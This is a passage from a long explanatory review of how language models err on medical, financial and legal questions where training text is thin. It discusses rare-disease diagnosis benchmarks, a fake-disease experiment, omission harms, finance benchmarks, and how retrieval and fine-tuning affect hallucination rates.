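Jiang and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 10,374 patient records, each with a confirmed genetic diagnosis and a list of standardised findings such as seizures or short stature. They gave the models only the findings and asked for five diseases in order of likelihood. They grouped the cases by Orphanet's estimates of prevalence, calling a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people in a million and less rare otherwise. The table shows how often the first suggestion was right in a sample of 2,000 cases.

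| Model | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 40.5% | 6.7% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |

Small and large models did about equally well on the less rare diseases, but large models did far better on the ultra-rare ones. The table overstates the benefit of reasoning because DeepSeek V4 Pro returned no usable answer for some of the harder cases when it reasoned. On the cases it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points. On Kim and colleagues' tasks, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by nearly ten points. This difference would be expected if many errors on ultra-rare diseases come from missing knowledge, although the two studies used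 different models and questions.

The decline was steep even within the ultra-rare group. Qwen2.5-VL 32B correctly diagnosed 45.8% of cases where the disease affects 10 to 90 people per million, 18.2% where it affects 1 to 9, and 0.4% where it affects fewer than one. Most wrong answers were presumably other real diseases, so the results don't show how often models invented a disease.

Prevalence is only a proxy for how much training text covers a disease, and the two can differ widely. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves, accounts for 405 of the collection's 1,167 less rare cases. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on the less rare group fell from about 40% to about 10%. That was still two to six times their accuracy on the ultra-rare group, compared with roughly nine to 25 times before, so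 much of the original difference came from a few well-known diseases.

Another benchmark, RareArena, gives more direct evidence that the amount of literature matters. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy on it did not fall as diseases became rarer, but followed the number of times PubMed mentions a disease. They object that RareArena takes its cases from published reports, so even the rarest diseases in it have some literature. In their own data, they used the number of patient records as a stand-in for how much attention a disease had received. When they compared diseases with similar numbers of records, about 95% of the gap between the two groups remained. However, the number of records in one curated collection is a poor measure of training text, and they accept that they have not separated prevalence from exposure.

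They nevertheless argue that the models fail to use evidence in the prompt, since a conventional program got 25.6% of the ultra-rare cases right from the same patient findings. But the program matched those findings against stored profiles of 8,553 diseases, while the models had to remember which findings each disease causes. The program's success therefore shows that the findings are informative, not that the models knew the profiles and failed to apply them. Its accuracy is also uncertain, because one curator created nearly all the patient records and many of the profile entries. Under a stricter control for this overlap, accuracy fell to 5.2%.

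Abstaining can't make a model reliable if it is rarely right. If a model's first suggestion is right in a share *p* of all cases and it answers only a share *c* of them, its accuracy on the cases it answers can't exceed *p*/*c*. Llama 3.1 8B would be right for 46 of 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases. If it answered only the 100 cases it was most confident about, it could be right in at most 46% of them, even if its confidence picked out every correct answer. Its stated confidence was little better than chance at identifying correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL 32B was much better at recognising its correct answers, but it was still wrong in 84% of cases when it answered only the 16% it was most confident about. DeepSeek V4 Pro has enough correct answers that the limit doesn't matter at that coverage.

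Real hospital notes appear to be difficult too. *MIMIC-RD* took mentions of rare diseases from clinical notes and had four medical students check them. It found that models performed very poorly at suggesting the right rare disease, though earlier research had reported better results. Notes written during ordinary care are probably messier than curated case records, so some of the difficulty may come from finding the relevant details.

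### An invented disease with four sources

When a topic has almost no coverage, a few false documents can also supply all the information a model has about it. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tested this with an invented condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, the condition was said to come from using screens and to cause sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Her team put two blog posts and two fake preprints about it online, with information that the magazine describes as obviously wrong. Osmanovic Thunström discusses the experiment in the Scientific American podcast episode *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

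*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, which summarises an investigation by *Nature*, reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity went on to present the disease as real. The chatbots added details of their own and advised people to see an eye specialist. A journal article also cited the fake preprints, and the journal later retracted it.

The experiment doesn't establish how the claim reached the chatbots. Copilot and Perplexity search the web, so they may have fetched the fake documents when asked about the disease. They seem less likely to have learned it in pretraining, because there were only four documents and models usually need many exposures to retain a fact. However, "bixonimania" is a new word with no other meaning, which may make it easier to learn. If the claim came from search, retrieval caused the error, and a model answering without search might have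 been more likely to say it had never heard of the condition.

People invented bixonimania and the chatbots repeated it, which differs from a model inventing a disease to fill a gap. A model that learned the claim in training would not be hallucinating by Bang and colleagues' definition, and training it to abstain when it lacks information might not help. A better defence would be to notice that every source leads back to the same few documents.

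The experiment shows that such a claim can spread, but it does not establish an error rate. Researchers also cannot reliably repeat it with the same disease, because news coverage has since added many documents that explain the hoax, and current models may have learned from them.

*Multi model assurance analysis* instead put the fabrication in the prompt, using 300 fictional patient descriptions that physicians had checked. Each contained one false detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, physical sign or medical condition. Six models elaborated on the false detail in 50–82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, while changing the temperature made no significant difference. As with Szelestey and colleagues' false premises, some of these failures may not come from missing knowledge.

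*MHB*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues, used more complex clinical tasks and defined hallucination as plausible but factually incorrect information. The best model had a hallucination rate of 29.1%, and all the models had trouble with fabricated data and nonexistent guidelines. Both studies set traps for the models, so their rates are much higher than a doctor should expect from ordinary questions.

### Invented references

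Early chatbots were notorious for citing medical papers that did not exist. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* raised the problem of erroneous medical references in 2024, when health care was quickly adopting models such as GPT-4. Error rates from that period are a poor guide to current models. Smith and colleagues' 2026 study is a better one, although it covered many fields and did not report a separate medical rate for each model. It found that the strongest models mostly cited real works even without search.

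Nature's news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking tools, estimated that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 probably contain invalid references generated by AI. The estimate covers all fields and includes books and conference papers. Like the database of court cases, it can't show how often models invent references.

### Harm from what a model leaves out

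High examination scores do not guarantee safe advice. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) notes that Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing examinations. It also cites a study in which physicians judged 5–13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions to be unsafe. An answer can be unsafe without containing anything false, for example if it fails to tell somebody with chest pain to seek help.

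*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded in 2026) measured such omissions separately. The researchers took questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and altered details to conceal the patients' identities. This produced 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice. For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

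Across 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that retrieve documents, the share of cases with advice that could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission (leaving out something the patient needs) rather than errors of commission (recommending something harmful). Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than inaction on this measure.

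Weaker systems made an even larger share of their severe errors by omission. Harmful recommendations therefore probably created a risk of severe harm in no more than about 5% of cases, even for the worst system. Most of those recommendations presumably involved real treatments. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting specialists. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medication, which are real measures but were dangerous in her case.

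The benchmark can hardly detect fabrication. A grading model compares each recommendation with the list of actions that physicians rated, and recommendations that match nothing on it do not affect the score. Physicians had already checked that every listed action was clinically plausible, so a nonexistent drug would probably match nothing and go uncounted. The researchers did not grade citations either. The 24.6% figure is therefore not a hallucination rate or an upper limit on one.

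The models may have omitted some recommendations because the original prompt didn't explicitly ask for complete ones. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, and the grader often marked an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The general models did better when a prompt asked for complete recommendations, which suggests that they could already produce some of what they had left out. The same prompt made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because their developers had already tuned them for this kind of advice. Even so, the clinical tools outperformed the best general models as a group. Retrieval may have supplied missing knowledge, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the developers' tuning.

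Automated grading seems reasonably reliable here. The grader's agreement with physicians (kappa 0.80) was slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78), on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which different language models hardly agreed when assigning absolute scores. Matching an answer to a list of actions is easier than deciding how good the answer is. But the list reflects the judgement of specialists who mostly work in academic hospitals, and practice may differ elsewhere.

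Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 practising physicians, each of whom wrote management plans for six cases. The physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone, but still scored below many AI systems working without a doctor. Those who used AI sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its useful suggestions out of their plans. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the assistant's. Human review is therefore an unreliable way to correct omissions. A doctor can look up a drug name that looks wrong, but an incomplete answer gives no sign of which test is missing.

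Models seem to omit facts more often than they invent them when summarising medical notes. Respan's *Clinical AI hallucination*, a software vendor's guide, reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% from one study of clinical summaries. Thin training data is a poor explanation for either error, because the notes are in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues warn that their figures are not rates of harm to patients, because no patient received the advice. Evidence from clinics is only beginning to appear. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a diagnostic chatbot in a primary care clinic. Feasibility studies are usually too small to measure rare but serious errors, and patients with ultra-rare diseases seldom visit any one clinic.

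## What evaluations in finance have shown

Most questions about a company's accounts have one exact answer, which changes every quarter. A model trained on a lot of text about industrial valves can't work out from it what a small valve maker earned last spring, so most financial tasks, and most benchmarks, supply the company's filing or a way to find it. An error may then have nothing to do with thin training data, because the model may lack the figure, misread the table that contains it, or calculate wrongly.

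Suppose a toolmaker reports 2024 revenue of $412.0 million, operating income of $49.4 million, and net income, after interest and tax, of $33.0 million. Its operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue, is 12.0%. In 2023 it had revenue of $388.0 million and operating income of $38.8 million. Here are five wrong answers a model might give for the 2024 operating margin.

| Answer | Where the number came from | Cause |
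|---|---|---|
| 15.0% | A typical margin for toolmakers, with no filing in the prompt | Missing knowledge |
| 10.0% | 38.8 ÷ 388.0, from the column for 2023 | Misread table |
| 8.0% | 33.0 ÷ 412.0, from the row for net income | Misread table |
| 13.6% | 49.4 ÷ 362.6, dividing by costs instead of revenue | Wrong calculation |
| 11.2% | 49.4 ÷ 412.0, with a slip in the division | Arithmetic |

All five look plausible for a toolmaker. Putting the filing in the prompt can remove the first error but not the other four, since the model already had the filing when it made them. If the model lists its inputs, a reader can spot the wrong column or row, and can find the last two errors by repeating the calculation from those inputs.

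### Recalling revenue without documents

Gaps in a model's knowledge are easiest to study with closed-book questions, because the model has no filing to misread. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models 197,011 such questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges, in years from 1980 to 2022. They chose revenue because filings state it directly, so a model only needs to remember it.

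The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was less than 10% off, and as a hallucination if it was further off. A reply without a number counted as neither. This definition of hallucination covers more than made-up numbers. If a model gives the previous year's revenue for a company that has since grown by a quarter, the answer counts as a hallucination even though the number is real. The same mistake counts as a correct answer if the company grew by only 5%. The link between company size and accuracy hardly changed when the researchers scored GPT-4o's answers with a tolerance of 5% or 20% instead.

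Accuracy depended heavily on the year. Llama 3 70B gave the right revenue for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995, the year from which annual filings are freely available online. All four of the main models also did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on the three years before. Shah and colleagues do not explain this dip, which may be due to the format of annual reports. A US annual report normally includes three years of revenue. When GPT-4o's training data ended in autumn 2023, a company's 2020 revenue had usually appeared in three reports, its 2021 revenue in two and its 2022 revenue in one. Dahl and colleagues found a similar weakness on the newest Supreme Court decisions in their sample.

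To measure the effect of company size, the researchers fitted this formula:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β log₁₀(market value) + an adjustment for the year

Here *p* is the probability of a given outcome, such as a correct answer, and market value is the total price of the company's shares. For a company with ten times the market value, the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e^β times as high. The table shows the values of e^β, calculated from the published coefficients.

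| Model | Odds of a correct number | Odds of a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

The models gave more wrong numbers about large companies than about small ones, as the paper reports, but the increase in right numbers was much bigger. Whether they "hallucinate more" about large companies depends on whether wrong numbers are measured as a share of all questions or only of those the models answered with a number. For example, Llama 3 70B might give the right revenue for a small company 20% of the time, a wrong number 30% of the time and no number otherwise. These starting rates are invented, but the changes follow from the model's coefficients.

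| Outcome | Small company | Company ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 41% |
| Wrong number | 30% | 34% |
| No number | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong, of the numbers given | 60% | 46% |
| Wrong, of the questions not answered correctly | 38% | 58% |

A number that a model gives is more likely to be right if it concerns the larger company. But when the model lacks the right figure for that company, it is more likely to give a wrong one than to decline to answer. Shah and colleagues calculate hallucination rates by year using only cases where the model lacks the right figure, so their finding that these rates are higher for years on which models are more accurate doesn't mean that a number for a recent year is less trustworthy.

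Partial familiarity could produce both effects. If a familiar name suppresses refusal in other models as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a well-known company's name would prompt an answer even when the model never learned the revenue for that year. Text about a large company also contains many other figures, such as quarterly sales, analysts' forecasts and revenue from other years, and the model can give one of these instead of the correct one. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4's answers about popular subjects. Shah and colleagues suggest that the models are more confident about large companies and recent years, but they did not examine any model's internal activations.

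One of their charts makes the pattern look stronger than it is. It shows how many years Llama 3 70B got right for each company and how many it answered with a wrong number, and the largest companies have high counts of both. A company listed for 40 years has 40 chances to add to either count, and large companies tend to stay listed longer. The link between size and accuracy is better supported, because it also held among 430 companies listed in all 43 years.

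Market value is only a proxy for how much training text covers a company. The models also did better on companies whose shares more people held through the trading app Robinhood, whose filings people downloaded more often, and whose annual reports were easier to read. Attention from professional investors on Bloomberg terminals made almost no difference. The researchers tested these measures one at a time, so company size may explain several of the results. Size may also make guessing easier, because a giant company's revenue seldom changes much in a year. A model that has learned only the revenue's rough scale may still come within 10% of the correct figure.

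In a small follow-up, the researchers asked GPT-4o to state a company's past revenue, forecast the next figure, and then recommend buying or selling the shares or report insufficient knowledge. Across 2,751 companies, a tenfold increase in company size raised the odds of a "buy" recommendation by 8% and lowered the odds of reporting insufficient knowledge by 6%. These effects are small and come from one model and one year's recommendations.

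### When the filing is in the prompt

FinanceBench, a set of questions about listed companies' filings, was an influential early test of chatbots in 2023. Researchers have since tried to distinguish the kinds of mistakes models make when given the relevant text.

Wang, whose probes for detecting wrong answers appear in an earlier section, also sorted by cause the errors that a model repeated in all eight further attempts at a question. FinQA's answer key includes the calculation behind each answer, so a program could compare it with the model's written reasoning. In 38–53% of these errors, depending on the model, the reasoning included every figure the calculation needed but reached the wrong result, as with the toolmaker's margin of 13.6%. Another 27–38% left out at least one required figure, typically because the model had used a different row or period. In 11–12%, the size was right but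 the sign was wrong, so that a fall in profit became a rise. Most of the rest were refusals and errors of scale, such as an answer ten times too large.

Because the prompt supplied the figures, scarce training text explains few of these errors. But the models were small, and Wang switched off built-in reasoning in the only model that had it. Larger models with a calculator would presumably make fewer arithmetic errors, so a larger share of their errors would come from choosing the wrong figures.

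*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes FAITH, a 2025 benchmark that hides part of an annual report and requires a model to restore it from context, using tables from S&P 500 companies. These companies are among the most heavily covered in the world, and a model might reproduce a hidden figure from its training data. FAITH is therefore better suited to measuring how faithfully models use a document than to measuring how they behave where training data are thin.

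PHANTOM, also from 2025, gives a model a question, an extract from a US filing and an answer, and tests whether the model can tell if the extract supports the answer. Another model wrote both the sound answers and the faulty ones. PHANTOM also surrounds each extract of about 500 tokens with real filing text, up to a total of 30,000 tokens, and reports that models checked answers less accurately as the text grew. A PHANTOM score measures how well a model catches planted errors, not how often it would make such errors itself.

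More than four-fifths of PHANTOM's faulty answers misrepresent the source, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of error. Chen and colleagues therefore used a model to insert nine kinds of error, with 454 attempts at each, and recorded which errors a detector missed. The results for seven of the nine kinds follow.

| Planted error | Share missed |
|---|---|
| False regulatory requirement | 5.3% |
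| Changed number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Swapped name | 17.6% |
| Added claim that the filing does not support | 26.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |
| Error in PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |

The detector was good at catching altered figures, probably because it could compare them directly with the filing, but it was much worse at judging reasoning. For most kinds of error, answers that differed more from the correct one were harder to catch, so the detector caught a single changed digit more reliably than a rewritten paragraph. Chen and colleagues found that the length of the filing text made no difference, whereas PHANTOM found that it did.

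The overall accuracy figures are less informative because 3,654 of the 4,086 answers contained a confirmed error, so a program that flagged everything would have been right 89% of the time. The detector's accuracy was lower, at 80.2%, but it was more useful than that program because the published rates imply that it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the sound answers. Chen and colleagues then wrote a two-stage prompt for classifying answers as faulty or sound before classifying the type of fault. This raised accuracy to 95.6%, but the new detector was also given the correct answer, which a bank checking a model's work would not have.

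In the original PHANTOM pairs, faulty answers averaged 77 words and sound ones averaged 35, so a detector could score well by flagging long answers without using the filing.

### Korean terms and questions without an answer

Bank customers often ask several questions in a row, and the bank's documents do not always contain the answer. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such conversations in Korean, using documents from the country's financial regulator and its consumer agency. It contains 404 conversations with one planted error each and 404 without errors. Some errors change a number or a qualifying word, some contradict an earlier turn, and some misuse a financial term. Financial terms are easy to misuse in Korean because many technical terms of Chinese origin have several meanings. Some Korean financial arrangements also have no close Western equivalent,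 such as *jeonse*, a lease for which the tenant pays a large refundable deposit instead of monthly rent.

Several open models were barely better than chance at deciding whether a reply contained an error. Llama 3.1 8B caught 96% of the errors but flagged so many error-free replies that its accuracy was only 54%. Qwen3 8B raised few false alarms but caught only 53% of the errors, for an accuracy of 72%. Llama 3.3 70B also scored 72%.

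About a tenth of the conversations contain a question that the retrieved passages don't answer. To create a hallucination in these cases, Cho and colleagues kept a correct reply but replaced the passages with similar ones that lacked the key information. The reply may still be true, but it counts as a hallucination because nothing in the prompt supports it. A checker should reject that reply and accept one that admits the documents don't cover the question. Every model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was worst at recognising when such an admission was justified.

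Among the benchmarks that supply documents, this one comes closest to testing models where training data are thin, because models have probably been trained on much less text about Korean lending rules than about American ones. A checker trained on little text about a term may misjudge a reply even when given the right passage. But the benchmark has no matching set of questions about well-covered terms, so it can't measure how much of the difficulty comes from scarce training data.

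### Building a financial model

Analysts spend much of their time building financial models, which are linked spreadsheets that project a company's accounts or estimate its value. *FrontierFinance*, by Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), sets 25 modelling tasks. For each, the agent receives a detailed brief and has to find the company's filings online. One task is to produce a spreadsheet and an investment memo on a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. Finance professionals wrote the marking schemes, built their own models for comparison, and graded ten of the tasks.

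| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Spreadsheets easier to rebuild than to repair | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. According to Krumdick and colleagues, the agents were good at extracting information from filings but poor at turning it into a precise, checkable spreadsheet, which is a failure of workflow rather than knowledge. Under the marking scheme, a spreadsheet fails outright if it uses the wrong financial year or if it contains only typed-in numbers, because without formulas nobody could test a different assumption.

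Errors also spread through linked spreadsheet cells. Suppose a business will produce $100 million in cash next year, growing by 2% a year forever. A standard formula values the business by dividing the first year's cash by the discount rate minus the growth rate. At a discount rate of 8%, that is 100 ÷ 0.06, or about $1.67 billion. At 9%, it is about $1.43 billion. Using 9% when the correct rate is 8% therefore lowers the valuation by nearly $240 million, even if every figure from the filing is right.

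Automated grading was unreliable on these tasks. A language model acting as judge consistently gave the agents higher scores than the experts did. Its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.20 when it used general guidelines, and at 0.62 when it had the detailed marking scheme.

### Scores on tax, lending and analysts' tasks

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes four finance benchmarks run by Vals AI, a company that tests models. The table shows the best scores from early 2026 and any later ones on the same version of each test.

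| Benchmark | Task | Mainly tests | Early 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxEval v2 | Answer expert-checked tax questions | Tax rules and calculation | 77.1% | |
| MortgageTax | Extract details from tax certificates and work out the annual amount due | Reading, with some calculation | 69.4% | |
| CorpFin v2 | Answer questions on credit agreements that can exceed 200 pages | Reading | 68.3% | 73.2% |
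| Finance Agent v1.1 | Do an entry-level analyst's research | Search, reading and calculation | 63.3% | 64.4% |

The later figures come from Vals AI's *CorpFin* (August 2026) and *Finance Agent v1.1* (May 2026). TaxEval probably depends more on remembered rules than the other three, but Stanford HAI gives no separate scores for common and obscure rules. On the first three benchmarks, the top 15 models score within about five percentage points of one another. Vals AI has since retired CorpFin as saturated, though the best model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

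Progress is hard to track because the tests change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.3% on version 1.1 of Finance Agent and 51.0% on version 2, which has harder questions and stricter marking. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% on version 2 and 67.8% on version 2.1. On 25 November 2026, Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2, which led its overall ranking, at 69.5% on version 2.1.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) separates the version 2 results by type of question, which makes them the most useful for locating the errors. The agents could use a calculator and search the web and the US regulator's database of filings. These are the best scores any model achieved on six of the nine types.

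| Type of question | Best score |
|---|---|
| Analysing a company's earnings | 84.8% |
| Extracting and calculating reported figures | 81.8% |
| Analysing disclosures | 74.5% |
| Comparing the valuations of similar companies | 52.0% |
| Analysing the prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% |

Scores fall as tasks require reconciling more documents and linking more steps. The scoring method may explain part of this drop, because an answer earns nothing if it misses any fact or number the test requires, and longer tasks offer more chances to miss one. The best model passed every check on just over half of the questions.

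The marking also helps explain why models look much better at the same skill on another test. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.4% on Vals AI's benchmark for building financial models in Excel. In one of the benchmark's two modes, the agent fills in a template, and software compares each cell with the expected value. In the other, the agent builds the spreadsheet from nothing and, according to Vals AI, earns partial credit for correct numbers, working formulas and professional presentation. A spreadsheet with one wrong discount rate could do well under that scheme but score zero on Finance Agent.

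Models seldom recall the revenue of small companies. The Finance Agent results can't show whether questions about these companies are also harder for an agent that can open the filing, because Vals AI sorts the results by type of question and not by company size.

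## Whether supplying documents or more specialised training closes the gap

In tests, retrieving documents removes many of a model's errors but leaves others, and further training on text from the field sometimes makes a model invent more than it did before. If thin training text causes the errors, both methods should prevent them. For example, an agent that can open a small company's filing does not have to remember the company's revenue.

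### Five steps between a question and its answer

With retrieval, the system forms a query, searches a collection, selects a few results, reads them and writes an answer, rather than relying on recall. It can fail at any of these steps when the question is obscure, such as who must pay for a boundary fence in Missouri.

Writing a good search query requires some of the knowledge the model lacks. Missouri's statutes use the term "division fence", and counties can vote to adopt a different rule from the general one. A model that has read little Missouri law may search for "boundary fence cost" without finding out which county the land is in. The problem is harder with rare diseases, because the most useful search term is often the diagnosis itself.

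The search can find only what the collection contains. A ruling that exists only as a scan on a court's server won't turn up, however good the query is. Material that is scarce in training text is therefore often scarce in search engines' collections too.

Retrieval software usually ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the query and passes the top few to the model. Kansas's fence statutes are worded much like Missouri's, so a search for Missouri's may return Kansas's instead. The legal research tools tested in 2024 made this kind of mistake, as did the system that offered models five clinical codes to choose from.

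A model given the right passage may still misread it or add to it. Vectara, a company that builds retrieval software, has ranked models since 2023 by how faithfully they use supplied text. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently contradict relevant documents or add unsupported information. On the part of Google's FACTS benchmark that supplies a document, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the closed-book test, at 76.4%, though the two tests use different questions.

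### When the right document is missing

Let *r* be the share of questions for which the right document reaches the model. Let *w*₁ be the share of those questions that it answers wrongly, and *w*₀ the share it answers wrongly when the document doesn't arrive. Then

wrong answers = *r* × *w*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *w*₀

Thin coverage tends to lower *r*, because obscure documents are harder to find, and it raises *w*₀, because the model falls back on what it learned in training. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that the model receives the right document for 95% of questions on a well-covered topic and 70% on an obscure one, and misuses it 5% of the time on both.

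| Wrong answers, of all questions | Well-covered topic | Obscure topic |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 10% | 60% |
| With retrieval | 5.3% | 21.5% |
| With retrieval, declining if the document is missing | 4.8% | 3.5% |

Retrieval alone narrows the gap between the topics from 50 percentage points to 16. Allowing the model to decline questions as well closes the remaining gap, but 30% of the questions on the obscure topic then go unanswered.

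To decline when it should, a model must detect that the document it needs is missing. In August 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested this with 204 questions on long texts, measuring whether models invented evidence for a metric that the target document did not contain. GPT-5.5 avoided this 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but its entry is labelled "agentic", so it may have had help that the others lacked.

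Retrieval in law or banking is probably harder than this. A search for a precedent that doesn't exist returns a dozen real cases on related points, any of which might seem to answer the question. In the Korean banking conversations that Cho and colleagues built, every model was worst at recognising when a reply correctly stated that the documents did not cover the question.

### Search on legal, medical and research questions

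HalluHard, a benchmark released in February 2026, tests whether search helps when a model must support its claims with citations. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model writes two follow-up questions to each, so every conversation has three turns. In each field except programming, the researchers ran 100 conversations and took up to five claims from every answer. An automated judge searched for each cited source, fetched the full text where it could, and compared it with the claim.

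A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either of two checks. The reference must exist and be correct in every detail, so a real case cited with the wrong year fails. The source must also support the whole claim. Admitting that it would need to look something up doesn't count against the model. In programming, the judge instead marks a whole response as a hallucination if it contains a false installation step, import or function call. These rates therefore include much more than fabrication.

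| Field | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a great deal with research papers and medical guidelines. In law it made no real difference to GPT-5.2, for which reasoning mattered more. Without reasoning or search, its rate on legal cases was 46.4%. This may be because models have already read many well-known judgments, so search adds less, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

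For research papers, the researchers also published separate failure rates for the two checks. Nearly every claim with a faulty reference also failed the second check, so subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cited a real paper that did not support them.

| Model | Faulty reference | Real reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
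| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the faulty references from GPT-5.2's and Claude's answers. But GPT-5.2 still misdescribed real papers almost as often as it did without search, so nearly all of its improvement came from citing papers that exist. With search, Claude's rate of unsupported claims fell by half.

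Part of the problem is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models could cite a paper without having seen the relevant passage. Claude also cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often retrieved research papers. The researchers think this probably explains the difference between the two models. An encyclopedia entry is easy to read and quote accurately, but it is a poor authority for a court filing or a treatment decision.

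The researchers suggest that unsupported claims outnumber faulty references because training data cover papers' titles more densely than their findings. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but its detailed findings often appear only in the full text, so a model can learn that the paper exists without learning its findings.

Outside programming, error rates rose as the conversations went on. Depending on the model, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references to research papers in the first turn came up again later. This fits with models conditioning on their own earlier output, and it means one bad search can affect several answers.

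In a separate test of 350 short questions, the researchers compared invented artworks and papers with obscure real ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models more often declined to answer about the invented items and more often gave wrong answers about the real ones. Their explanation is that an invented item leaves no consistent trace in training, whereas an obscure one leaves just enough to encourage a guess. If so, a model that decides when to search may not do so when asked about obscure real items, though the researchers did not test that.

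All the models in the benchmark came out in 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the comparison between the two kinds of failure is now more useful than the rates.

### Why adding facts by further training is difficult

Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas domain fine-tuning trains the model further on text from one field in an attempt to store the missing facts in those parameters.

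Fine-tuning resembles further pretraining, but a fine-tuning set usually contains each fact only a few times, and models need many exposures to store a fact well. Fine-tuning also changes parameters that already store other facts. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their small models on a new group of invented people, the models quickly lost the facts they had stored about the original group.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the side effects of fine-tuning a model on new facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first tested which factual questions a model could already answer, then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer sets with different proportions of new facts. The model learned new facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could answer before, and these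 errors increased roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this increase, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

One explanation is that such training teaches the model to guess as well as the facts themselves. Suppose the training set contains a question about an obscure fence dispute, together with the right answer. Nothing the model has already learned supports that answer, so training on it makes the model more likely to give other answers it has no basis for.

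### A financial model that learned to invent figures

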